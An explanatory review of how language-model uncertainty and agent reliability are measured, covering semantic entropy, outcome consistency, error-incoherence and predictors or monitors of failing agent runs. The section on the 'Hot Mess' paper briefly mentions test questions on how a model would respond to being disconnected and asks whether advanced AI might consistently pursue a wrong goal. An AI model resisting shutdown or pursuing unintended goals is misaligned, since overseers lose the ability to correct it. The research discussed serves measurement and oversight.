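Token and predictive entropy rise when a model spreads probability over different wordings of the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) illustrates this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over texts is still 0.94, but the entropy over cities is only 0.33 because the model now names Paris 90 percent of the time.

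Averaging over tokens can also hide disagreement between possible answers. Suppose an agent writes a 200-token explanation in which every token is certain except one, which is equally likely to be "approve" or "refuse". The average token entropy is only 0.005 bits, even though the agent's decision is completely unpredictable. Small uncertainties also add up. In a 300-token answer, an average of 0.01 bits per token amounts to 3 bits for the whole text, as much as a choice among eight equally likely texts.

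### How semantic entropy works

Kuhn and colleagues proposed computing entropy over meanings. The calculation has four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Test pairs of answers for mutual *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model makes this judgment, taking the question into account, because "Paris" on its own makes no claim.
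3. Put answers that entail each other in the same cluster. Each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each existing cluster, and it starts a new cluster if it matches none of them.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute their entropy.

The last step needs token probabilities, which many companies don't reveal. *Discrete* semantic entropy uses the share of samples in each cluster instead, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it worked about as well.

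Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent how long returns are open, and ten runs produce ten different sentences. Six of them mean 30 days, three mean 14 days and one means 60 days. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits.

Treating every sentence as a separate answer would give 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples.

### Checking a small-model example

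In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) reports a large gap between token entropy and semantic entropy in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In one example, a small Qwen model had to choose the most sensible ending to a passage from four options. It answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. Grouping the samples by answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so the semantic entropy is 1.922 bits, close to the maximum of 2.32 for five samples.

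Mudgal explains that the model is confident about each token but not about which answer is correct. Mudgal adds that small models tend to give short answers, such as "A" or "Yes", in which every token has a probability above 0.999.

That can't be right for a one-letter answer, because the token is the answer. If D had a probability of 0.999, the chance of getting other letters in three of five samples would be about one in a hundred million. Mudgal's sampling settings would make it impossible, because they kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability, which would leave only D.

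A longer answer can vary more. The entropy of a text is the sum of its token entropies, averaged over the texts the model might write. A letter extracted from the text can't have more entropy than the text. Mudgal capped answers at 128 tokens and counted an average below 0.01 bits per token as effectively zero, which allows up to 1.28 bits for the whole text. But an average reported as 0.000 is below 0.0005 bits per token, or at most 0.064 bits over 128 tokens. The model would then produce its most likely text in at least 95 percent of runs, and the chance of three different answers in five samples would be roughly one in a thousand.

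The two measurements therefore probably describe different distributions. The software may have discarded unlikely tokens when computing token entropy but not when sampling, or the five samples may have used a different prompt. The disagreement between the samples could still be real, but the example doesn't show that a model can put all its probability on a one-letter answer and still give different answers from run to run.

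This casts doubt on Mudgal's broader finding that token entropy was near zero in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, whether or not the answers were correct. Other studies have found some signal in token probabilities. *Think Just Enough* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) uses token entropy as a confidence signal for reasoning models. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model's token probabilities predicted its errors on school mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.647, which is weak but better than chance.

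### The original experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four models from Meta's open OPT family, the largest with 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions and a similar number of questions about a supplied passage, and sampled ten answers to each. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on the trivia questions and 0.77 on the passage questions, better than predictive entropy with or without length normalization. Counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On trivia, the model gave an average of 3.9 different meanings when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

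Farquhar and colleagues extended the method in *Nature* to six newer models and five sets of questions, including biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations, compared with 0.691 for length-normalized predictive entropy, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal state.

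The researchers also applied semantic entropy to longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 little-known people, and they split these into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question several times. Disagreement between the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

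Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to find *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. They say the method doesn't help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it every time.

### Detecting errors and measuring predictability

Consistent mistakes matter differently depending on the purpose of the measurement. Suppose the shop's refund limit is $200 and a customer asks four agents what it is. If the shares in ten runs match each agent's true probabilities, the results might be:

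| Answers in ten runs | Semantic entropy | Correct answers | Best accuracy in forecasting the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 every time | 0 bits | 10 | 100% |
| $150 every time | 0 bits | 0 | 100% |
| $200 five times, $150 five times | 1 bit | 5 | 50% |
| $150 five times, $100 five times | 1 bit | 0 | 50% |

Semantic entropy gives the same score to the agent that always answers $150 and the agent that is always right. This is correct for a measure of predictability, because both agents are equally easy to forecast, but it means semantic entropy can't be used to detect the first agent's errors.

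Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty measures for language models are forms of clustering, which capture a model's internal consistency rather than its factual correctness. This is a serious objection to using them to guard against false answers. It is much less of a problem for predicting what the model will say, where consistency is the relevant property.

A model can be wrong because it is too predictable. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, ten times each. Both answered "heads" every time. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the models' token entropy was below 0.03 bits, even when the prompt asked for a fair coin.

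Entropy sets the lowest log loss a predictor can expect without knowing the random draw, but it doesn't identify the likely answer. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents that pass work to one another, where an uncertainty score alone leaves out the competing answers that a later step might need. Entropy also doesn't determine how often the best forecast will be right. An agent with two equally likely answers has an entropy of 1 bit, and an agent with four answers at probabilities of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 1.02 bits. Predicting the most likely answer is right half the time for the first agent and 80 percent of the time for the second.

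### Looking for errors when every sample agrees

Consistent mistakes are common enough to limit semantic entropy as an error detector. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that in some datasets a model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where all its samples agreed. Semantic entropy is zero on all questions where the samples agree, so its AUROC on them is 0.5.

Their alternative uses the raw scores that the model computes before softmax turns them into probabilities. Adding 10 to all four scores in the refund example would leave the probabilities unchanged, so softmax discards the overall level of the scores. Ma and colleagues suggest that this level is higher on material the model has seen often in training. They define the *semantic energy* of a cluster C, from *n* samples in total, as

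energy = (1/n) Σ (average of −z over the answer's tokens),

where *z* is the raw score of each chosen token and the sum runs over the answers in C. Lower energy indicates a more reliable answer.

On trivia questions, semantic energy raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75 for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 0.75 to 0.81 for a Baidu model. When all the samples agreed, its AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.67 across the two models and two datasets, which is better than chance (0.5) but still weak. Standard training also depends only on the model's probabilities, so the training objective doesn't directly tie the level of the raw scores to what the model has learned.

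Semantic energy helps very little in predicting a model's answers, because two models with the same probabilities behave identically even if their raw scores differ.

Comparing a model's answers with those of other models can also catch repeated mistakes. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when a model's own samples agree, other models disagree with it more often on wrong answers than on right ones. This disagreement is also evidence about correctness, and it doesn't mean the model is less likely to repeat its answer.

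### Which answers mean the same thing

Semantic entropy depends on the rule that sorts answers into clusters. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. Pishehvar and colleagues had the same problem with a question about the capital of Australia. Several samples correctly named Canberra but added different invented details, which raised the entropy nearly to its maximum. Extracting a short final answer before clustering fixed this.

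Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that two answers should count as equivalent if they give the same fact in response to the question, even if one says more, and that entailment is the wrong test for this. They tested standard entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as France's capital. The average score was 0.29, where 1 means equivalent. General-purpose text embeddings made the opposite error, giving an average similarity of 0.91 between a correct answer and a copy in which only the key fact had changed.

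Hoche and colleagues trained a small model to do the comparison instead. They sampled many answers to the same questions from a Llama model, and a larger model marked each as right or wrong. They then trained the small model to treat two right answers as similar, and a right and a wrong answer as different. Using this comparison in seven versions of existing methods improved the AUROC in 120 of 126 tests, none of which used the training questions. For semantic entropy, its average AUROC rose from 0.610 to 0.726. The comparisons also became about 30 times faster, because the model processes each answer once instead of every pair.

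These tests measure error detection, so they don't directly show that the new clusters are better for forecasting behavior. The right clusters depend on what is being forecast. Someone predicting whether the shop's agent will refund, refuse, escalate or ask a question can sort the runs by action, without an entailment test. But if the forecast is about what the agent will promise customers, it might be better to put "We will refund you" and "We will refund you within three days" in separate clusters.

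### Temperature and the cost of sampling

The right sampling temperature also depends on whether the goal is to detect errors or to predict behavior. For detecting errors, it can be tuned. Kuhn and colleagues got their best AUROC at a temperature of 0.5, where the samples were varied enough to reveal uncertainty but still fairly accurate. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Question Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* also finds that tuning the temperature improves semantic confidence scores over a fixed setting. For predicting behavior, the temperature has to match the one the model runs at. If the shop runs its agent at temperature 1, samples at 0.5 will make the agent look more predictable than it is. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 but graded an answer generated at 0.1. This is reasonable for detecting errors, but if users saw the answers generated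 at 0.1, the samples would overstate how much those answers vary.

Semantic entropy estimates also depend on the number of samples. If an agent gives an unusual answer in 5 percent of runs and its usual answer in the rest, ten samples will miss the unusual answer 60 percent of the time and give a semantic entropy of zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings the samples missed, which makes the entropy estimates more accurate.

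The computation needed for sampling can cancel out the benefit of a signal that predicts errors well. Pishehvar and colleagues tested semantic entropy for deciding which questions a small model should pass to a larger one. On 250 school mathematics problems, semantic entropy computed from ten samples predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.871. Using it to choose 56 percent of the problems to pass on gave 52.8 percent accuracy, compared with 43.5 percent when the same number were chosen at random and 48.4 percent when the larger model answered all of them. Mudgal also reported gains of up to 50 percentage points from this kind of routing, but used only 20 to 50 questions per test and did not compare the results with random routing.

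Suppose the router draws *k* samples from the small model for every question and passes on a share *r*. If one answer from the large model costs γ times as much as one from the small model, routing is cheaper than always using the large model only when

k + rγ < γ, or γ > k/(1 − r).

With ten samples per query and 56 percent of queries passed to the large model, routing would break even only if the large model cost about 23 times as much as the small one. Its estimated cost, based on its size, was about 12 times as much, so routing was 39 percent more expensive than sending every query to the large model. In a separate comparison, five samples predicted errors as well as ten, with AUROCs of 0.865 and 0.862, and made routing slightly cheaper than always using the large model. Using three samples lowered the AUROC to 0.791.

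The researchers also found that a high AUROC can come from easy distinctions. On computer-generated arithmetic problems, semantic entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 in two runs. A rule that only counted the digits and operations in each problem, without running any model, scored 0.839 and 0.830. On the school problems, a difficulty score based on the number of steps in the correct solution reached only 0.649, and semantic entropy did much better.

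Some methods use less compute by avoiding repeated sampling at the time of use. Some researchers train probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's activations. Gustafsson, Gao and Clifton (2026) instead train a small model on sampled answers to predict the distribution of meanings for a new question before the target model starts to answer. For predicting a model's behavior, that distribution is more useful than its entropy because it also shows which answers are likely.

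## Repeating the same task: agreement, consistency and variance

Semantic entropy summarizes repeated runs by their meanings. When an outcome has only two values, such as success and failure, it is simpler to count how often two runs match. If the shop's agent handles a certain refund request correctly with probability *p*, two runs are both right with probability p² and both wrong with probability (1 − p)². The agreement rate is therefore

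agreement = p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton University, use a rescaled version that they call *outcome consistency*:

consistency = (2p − 1)² = 2 × agreement − 1.

It is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails. Neither number is the success rate of the best forecast, which names the more likely outcome every time:

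| Chance of success | Agreement | Outcome consistency | Best forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 90% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 99% |

An agent with a 90 percent chance of success could therefore appear in three papers with scores of 0.82, 0.64 and 0.90.

Averaging over tasks loses more information. An average consistency of 0.64 could come from an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time on every task, in which case the best forecasts would be right 90 percent of the time. It could also come from an agent that is fully consistent on 64 percent of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, in which case the best forecasts would be right only 82 percent of the time. The best possible Brier score is 0.09 for both agents, because p(1 − p) is always a quarter of 1 − consistency.

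Outcome consistency also doesn't measure how an agent fails. An agent that makes five different mistakes in five runs gets a perfect score, even though nobody could predict its next mistake. The score also doesn't distinguish reliable success from reliable failure, so an agent with a 90 percent chance of success and one with a 10 percent chance both score 0.64. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend reporting how often all of *k* runs succeed. Over five runs, this is 59 percent for the first agent and 0.001 percent for the second.

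### Why a few runs flatter an agent

Researchers have to estimate *p* from the runs they make, and chance pushes the observed success rate away from one half. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time and gets five runs. The runs can't divide evenly. A 3–2 split gives a consistency of 0.04, a 4–1 split gives 0.36 and a 5–0 split gives 1. These splits have probabilities of 62.5, 31.25 and 6.25 percent, so the average score is 0.2 for an agent whose true consistency is zero. With *K* runs, the general formula is

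expected score = consistency + (1 − consistency)/K.

The Princeton formula includes this bias. Computing (K × score − 1)/(K − 1) removes it from a published average, turning 0.70 from five runs into about 0.63. Alternatively, the share of all pairs of runs that agree is an unbiased estimate of the agreement rate.

If every agent gets five runs, the bias shrinks the expected gaps between agents by a fifth but keeps them in the same order. The bias matters more in comparisons between studies with different numbers of runs. Five runs are also too few to judge consistency on a single task, because an agent with a 90 percent chance of success will get all five right 59 percent of the time and look perfectly consistent.

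### What counts as the same behavior

Two runs can agree in one respect and differ in another. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times each on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The models ran at temperature 1, and the simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

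The order in which agents called their tools had an average similarity of 0.87 between runs, where 1 means identical. The arguments they gave the tools, such as a date or a search phrase, overlapped by only 0.69. The final messages were identical in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons. The overlap in arguments was 0.52 for vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearly specified tasks.

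Runs were also correct more often when a model used similar tool sequences each time it repeated a task. When the similarity was at least 0.90, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent when it was lower. Yagubyan suggests using this similarity to estimate reliability without an answer key. But part of the relationship comes from the grading, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called every required tool. Skipping a required tool on some runs would therefore lower both the similarity and the share of correct runs. Differences in tool arguments had no clear relationship with success, so many of them were probably harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another.

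The Princeton study also scores outcomes, actions and resources separately. Actions get two scores, one for how often each type occurs and one for their sequence. If the shop's agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays the refund in one run, and swaps the first two steps in the next, the frequencies match. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits over three steps, so the sequence score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

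To score how consistently an agent uses resources, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation of cost, time or number of calls by its mean, average these ratios, and raise *e* to the negative of that average. An agent with an average ratio of 0.5 scores 0.61. This score is useful to a company planning a budget, but an agent can make the same decision on two runs even when one costs twice as much as the other.

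### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues used these scores to test whether agents have become more reliable as they have become more accurate. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times per task on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that involve browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and the researchers used only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. The oldest models date from early 2024 and the newest are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the study doesn't cover the GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

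Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Overall reliability averages consistency, robustness and the quality of the agent's own confidence ratings. Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when instructions are rephrased, data formats change or tools fail. Most models already scored close to the maximum on formats and tool failures, so those scores had little room to improve. Outcome consistency had plenty of room to improve but stayed low.

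Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task. The formula could also explain this. A model that always fails a task has a consistency of 1 on it, while a successor that solves it half the time has a consistency of 0. An agent's average consistency is guaranteed to be high only when its overall accuracy is near 0 or 100 percent. The minimum is 0.81 at 5 or 95 percent accuracy, but only 0.04 at 60 percent. Some weak models may therefore be consistent because they reliably fail, which the researchers also suspect on GAIA's harder tasks.

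Differences in temperature also complicate the comparison. Models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku ran at temperature zero, without the random draw, while reasoning models ran with their providers' defaults. Some of the newer models may look less consistent for this reason alone. GAIA agents also browse the live web, so two runs of the same task may involve different pages.

The study's "predictability" score measures only how well the agent's confidence in its work matched its results. After each run, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, with the full record of the run in view. This rating comes too late to help someone decide whether to start the run. The score also includes no forecasts from anyone other than the agent, and a separate assessor might find the same failures easier or harder to predict.

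Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence did little to raise most models' accuracy, with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 as modest exceptions. On GAIA, an agent's confidence has therefore become better evidence of its overall success rate, but not of which runs need checking.

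### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Repeated runs can also separate mistakes that a model makes every time from mistakes that come and go. Hägele and colleagues split a model's average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average behavior and the correct answer, and variance measures how far individual runs fall from that average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by error. It is 0 if all the error comes from mistakes the model repeats on every run, and it approaches 1 if almost all the error comes from differences between runs.

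The simplest case is a piece of code that either passes or fails a test. If an agent's code passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is then just *p*:

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.50 |
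| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% | 0.98 |

When an agent's chance of passing a task rises from 10 to 90 percent, its error falls from 0.90 to 0.10, but its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 10 to 90 percent. Its variance and agreement rate are the same at both levels, so its results are exactly as predictable as before. At a 99 percent chance of passing, almost all the remaining error is variance, yet a forecast of "pass" is nearly always right.

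A predictor needs to know the variance, p(1 − p), because it is the best Brier score anyone can expect without access to the random draw. Multiplying error-incoherence by the total error gives this variance. Suppose one model has an error of 0.40, of which 25 percent is variance, and another has an error of 0.10, of which 60 percent is variance. Their variances are 0.10 and 0.06, so a well-informed predictor can forecast the second model better, even though its error-incoherence is more than twice as high. Error-incoherence reliably ranks models by predictability only when their total errors are equal.

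*Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) criticizes the measure on similar grounds. A model with very little bias and variance can count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as coherent. One of the Hot Mess researchers replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues explain that they mainly care about what errors look like rather than how often they happen. That focus is reasonable for their purpose, which is to find out whether advanced AI systems are more likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically.

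### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence in Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several Qwen3 models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, SWE-bench coding problems, and questions about safety-related behavior, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers first found the link between longer reasoning and higher error-incoherence by comparing different questions.

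Harder questions usually take longer, so the paper also compares answers to the same question. It divides a model's samples for each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy, so the increase came from less consistent answers, not from a lower total error. SWE-bench runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

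The cause of the difference is less clear. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* argues that a short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify more. The extra variance would then come from the question rather than from any tendency of the model. Under either explanation, a long reasoning trace is a sign that the model's answers may vary more, but a predictor can't use the trace's length until the model has finished reasoning.

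The multiple-choice results also don't measure disagreement between identical runs. The researchers drew 30 samples per question, three for each of ten sets of worked examples, so some of the variance came from changes in the prompt, which a predictor would normally be given. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, the main results use the probabilities that the model gave each option when asked, and these could vary even if the model favored the same answer every time.

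Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers reduced it more reliably. With o4-mini, averaging the probabilities from *E* samples divided the variance by about *E* and left the bias unchanged. An averaged answer is therefore easier to forecast than a single one. Averaging helps less with agents, because an action such as paying a refund can't be averaged with other samples once the agent has taken it.

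These findings concern only whether runs match. *Latent Coherence (2026)* instead tests coherence, meaning whether a model's probability judgments fit together mathematically. When two wordings of the same question led to different amounts of reasoning, the longer reasoning was neither more nor less coherent.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but not on the hardest, and two other model families showed partly similar results. RobertM points out that in Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly in the hardest. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks of 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a procedure that steps toward the minimum of a function. Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias fell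 much faster, so error-incoherence rose. The revised summary calls the overall relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent".

### When wrong answers repeat

A model's wrong answers are also easier to predict if it keeps choosing the same wrong option. Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, sampled 20 answers to each question in two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. For the questions where the most common answer was wrong, they measured the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular wrong option. This share was well above what random choice among the options would give, and on many questions it was 100 percent. It was higher in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

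This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models' errors can be more variable on hard questions, because the two studies measure different things. Shen and Yao leave out every question where the right answer won the vote, and count only the wrong answers on the rest. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a model gives B in 12 of 20 runs and A in the other eight. All its wrong answers are B, so their concentration is 100 percent. But if those shares are the model's true probabilities, a predictor who always forecasts B will be right only 60 percent of the time.

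## Agent failure predictors: hard tasks or failing runs

An agent can solve a task on some runs and fail it on others. Task-level prediction forecasts which tasks the agent tends to fail, and run-level prediction forecasts which attempts at a task will fail. A company that wants to stop a failing run before it uses more computing time needs run-level prediction.

Several published systems read an agent's run, often while it is still in progress, and estimate the chance that it will fail. Their reported AUROCs are often between 0.85 and 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* that these scores are weak evidence that the systems can predict which runs of a given task will fail, because the tests pool runs of many different tasks. Their study, from North Carolina State University, uses repeated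 runs to separate task difficulty from run-level failure.

### Two Django tasks

Their example uses two tasks from Django, a framework for building websites. The same agent tried each task ten times, solving the easy one nine times and the hard one once. Suppose a predictor uses only these failure rates, so it gives every run of the easy task a 10 percent chance of failing and every run of the hard task a 90 percent chance.

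Ten of the 20 runs failed and ten succeeded, which gives 100 pairs for the AUROC, with ties again worth half a point:

| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| All | All | 100 | 90 |

The pooled AUROC is therefore 0.900. Within either task, every run has the same forecast, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.500. The predictor can help someone choose which task to attempt, but not whether to stop a run in progress.

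### Splitting the pooled score

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues call one model working on one task a *unit*. If *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same unit, then

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-unit AUROC.

In the Django example, *w* is 18 percent and the cross-unit AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988. The share *w* shrinks as a benchmark grows, because same-unit pairs increase in proportion to the number of tasks, while cross-unit pairs increase with the square of that number. With 500 tasks, half like the easy one and half like the hard one, *w* would be 0.07 percent.

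The study's datasets have similar or smaller shares. Two contain coding runs from the agents SWE-agent and OpenHands, with the OpenHands runs on tasks from the SWE-rebench collection. The third comes from *LiveClawBench* (2026), in which Long, Du and colleagues ran 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, three times each on personal-assistant tasks. The fourth, from *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), contains ten attempts by each of two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and a Qwen3.6 model, at each of 500 coding tasks.

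| Runs | Number of runs | Tasks | Units with both outcomes | Same-unit pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, three Llama 3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench, one Qwen3 model | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 | 0.003% |
| LiveClawBench, 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 | 0.009% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 | 0.068% |

More than 99.93 percent of the pairs therefore compare different units. If a predictor's within-task AUROC on the Laguna runs rose from 0.5 to 1, the same-unit pairs would add only 0.0003 to its pooled score.

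The pair counts don't prove that the published predictors lack run-level information. A monitor that recognized failing runs would also rank runs from different tasks better, so its pooled score would rise. But the pooled score can't show whether the monitor recognized failing runs or hard tasks.

### Predictors that ignore the run

To find out how high a score task difficulty alone can produce, the researchers built a "difficulty oracle" that forecasts each run from its unit's failure rate. For the pooled score, they left out the run being forecast so that its own result couldn't influence the forecast. They compared the oracle with predictors that read the first few turns of each SWE-agent run:

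| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unit's failure rate | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| Task description and code repository | 0.598 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

The oracle matches the best published scores without any information about the current run. It isn't practical for new tasks because their failure rates are unknown, and the task description was a weak substitute here. Better task descriptions can come closer to the oracle. For example, Ge and colleagues' ratings reached 0.841 on coding tasks before any run began.

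On LiveClawBench, a task's difficulty level and subject area predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for predictors that read the run. Long and colleagues set the difficulty levels from DeepSeek-V4-Pro's results on each task, so this predictor in effect uses one model's failures to predict those of all 17 models. In another test on these runs, a predictor that used only the unit's other attempts had an AUROC of 0.894 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding the complete record of the current run raised the AUROC to 0.923 but didn't improve the Brier score.

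### Testing published monitors and hidden states

The study's own predictors might have been weak, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested other researchers' methods. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce a run to a sequence of action types, such as "search" and "edit", and learn which sequences tend to precede failure. Their highest reported AUROC is 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method and got an AUROC of 0.81 on complete SWE-agent runs, close to the published 0.80. After one turn, the rebuilt version scored 0.565 with all tasks pooled and 0.507 when comparing runs of the same task.

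The rebuilt version also showed that the original test leaked information about the outcome, because it checked runs at fixed fractions of their final length. Nobody knows that length while a run is still going, and failed runs tend to be longer. Replacing the 25 percent mark with a fixed number of turns lowered the AUROC from 0.630 to 0.566.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) stops benchmark runs once their outcome seems clear. It removes 13 to 26 percent of the steps while predicting 89 to 97 percent of outcomes correctly. On the SWE-rebench runs, its pooled AUROC was up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps, and still below 0.58 at the end of the run. Weak within-task prediction matters less for EarlyEval's purpose, estimating an agent's overall success rate with fewer steps, than it would for a company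 deciding which customer's run to stop.

A model's activations might contain signs of failure that its visible actions don't. Linear probes trained on activations after one, three, five and ten turns had an average within-task AUROC of 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.509 for the Qwen3.6 model, where 0.5 is chance. The best result that was clearly above chance was 0.551. The code repository and the length of the run so far could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations, so the probes could extract information when it was there. The Laguna experiment was large enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

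Other studies have more encouraging results. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that probes on hidden states detect failing runs early and outperform monitors of behavior. Task difficulty could explain some of that success, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't repeat the paper's experiments. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that internal states were better than transcript length for detecting whether an agent's run had failed. This is evidence that length doesn't fully explain why internal states help detect failure, though those states can also reflect task difficulty.

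### Later turns and weaker agents

Before an agent starts, runs of the same task differ only in their random draws, so a predictor without access to those draws can't beat a within-task AUROC of 0.5. Runs become distinguishable only as the agent makes choices that vary between them. Suppose that after five turns, half the runs of a task are on a path with a 60 percent chance of success and half are on a path with a 40 percent chance. A monitor that identified the path every time would still have a within-task AUROC of only 0.60, so a low AUROC, like a low skill score, doesn't always mean a poor predictor.

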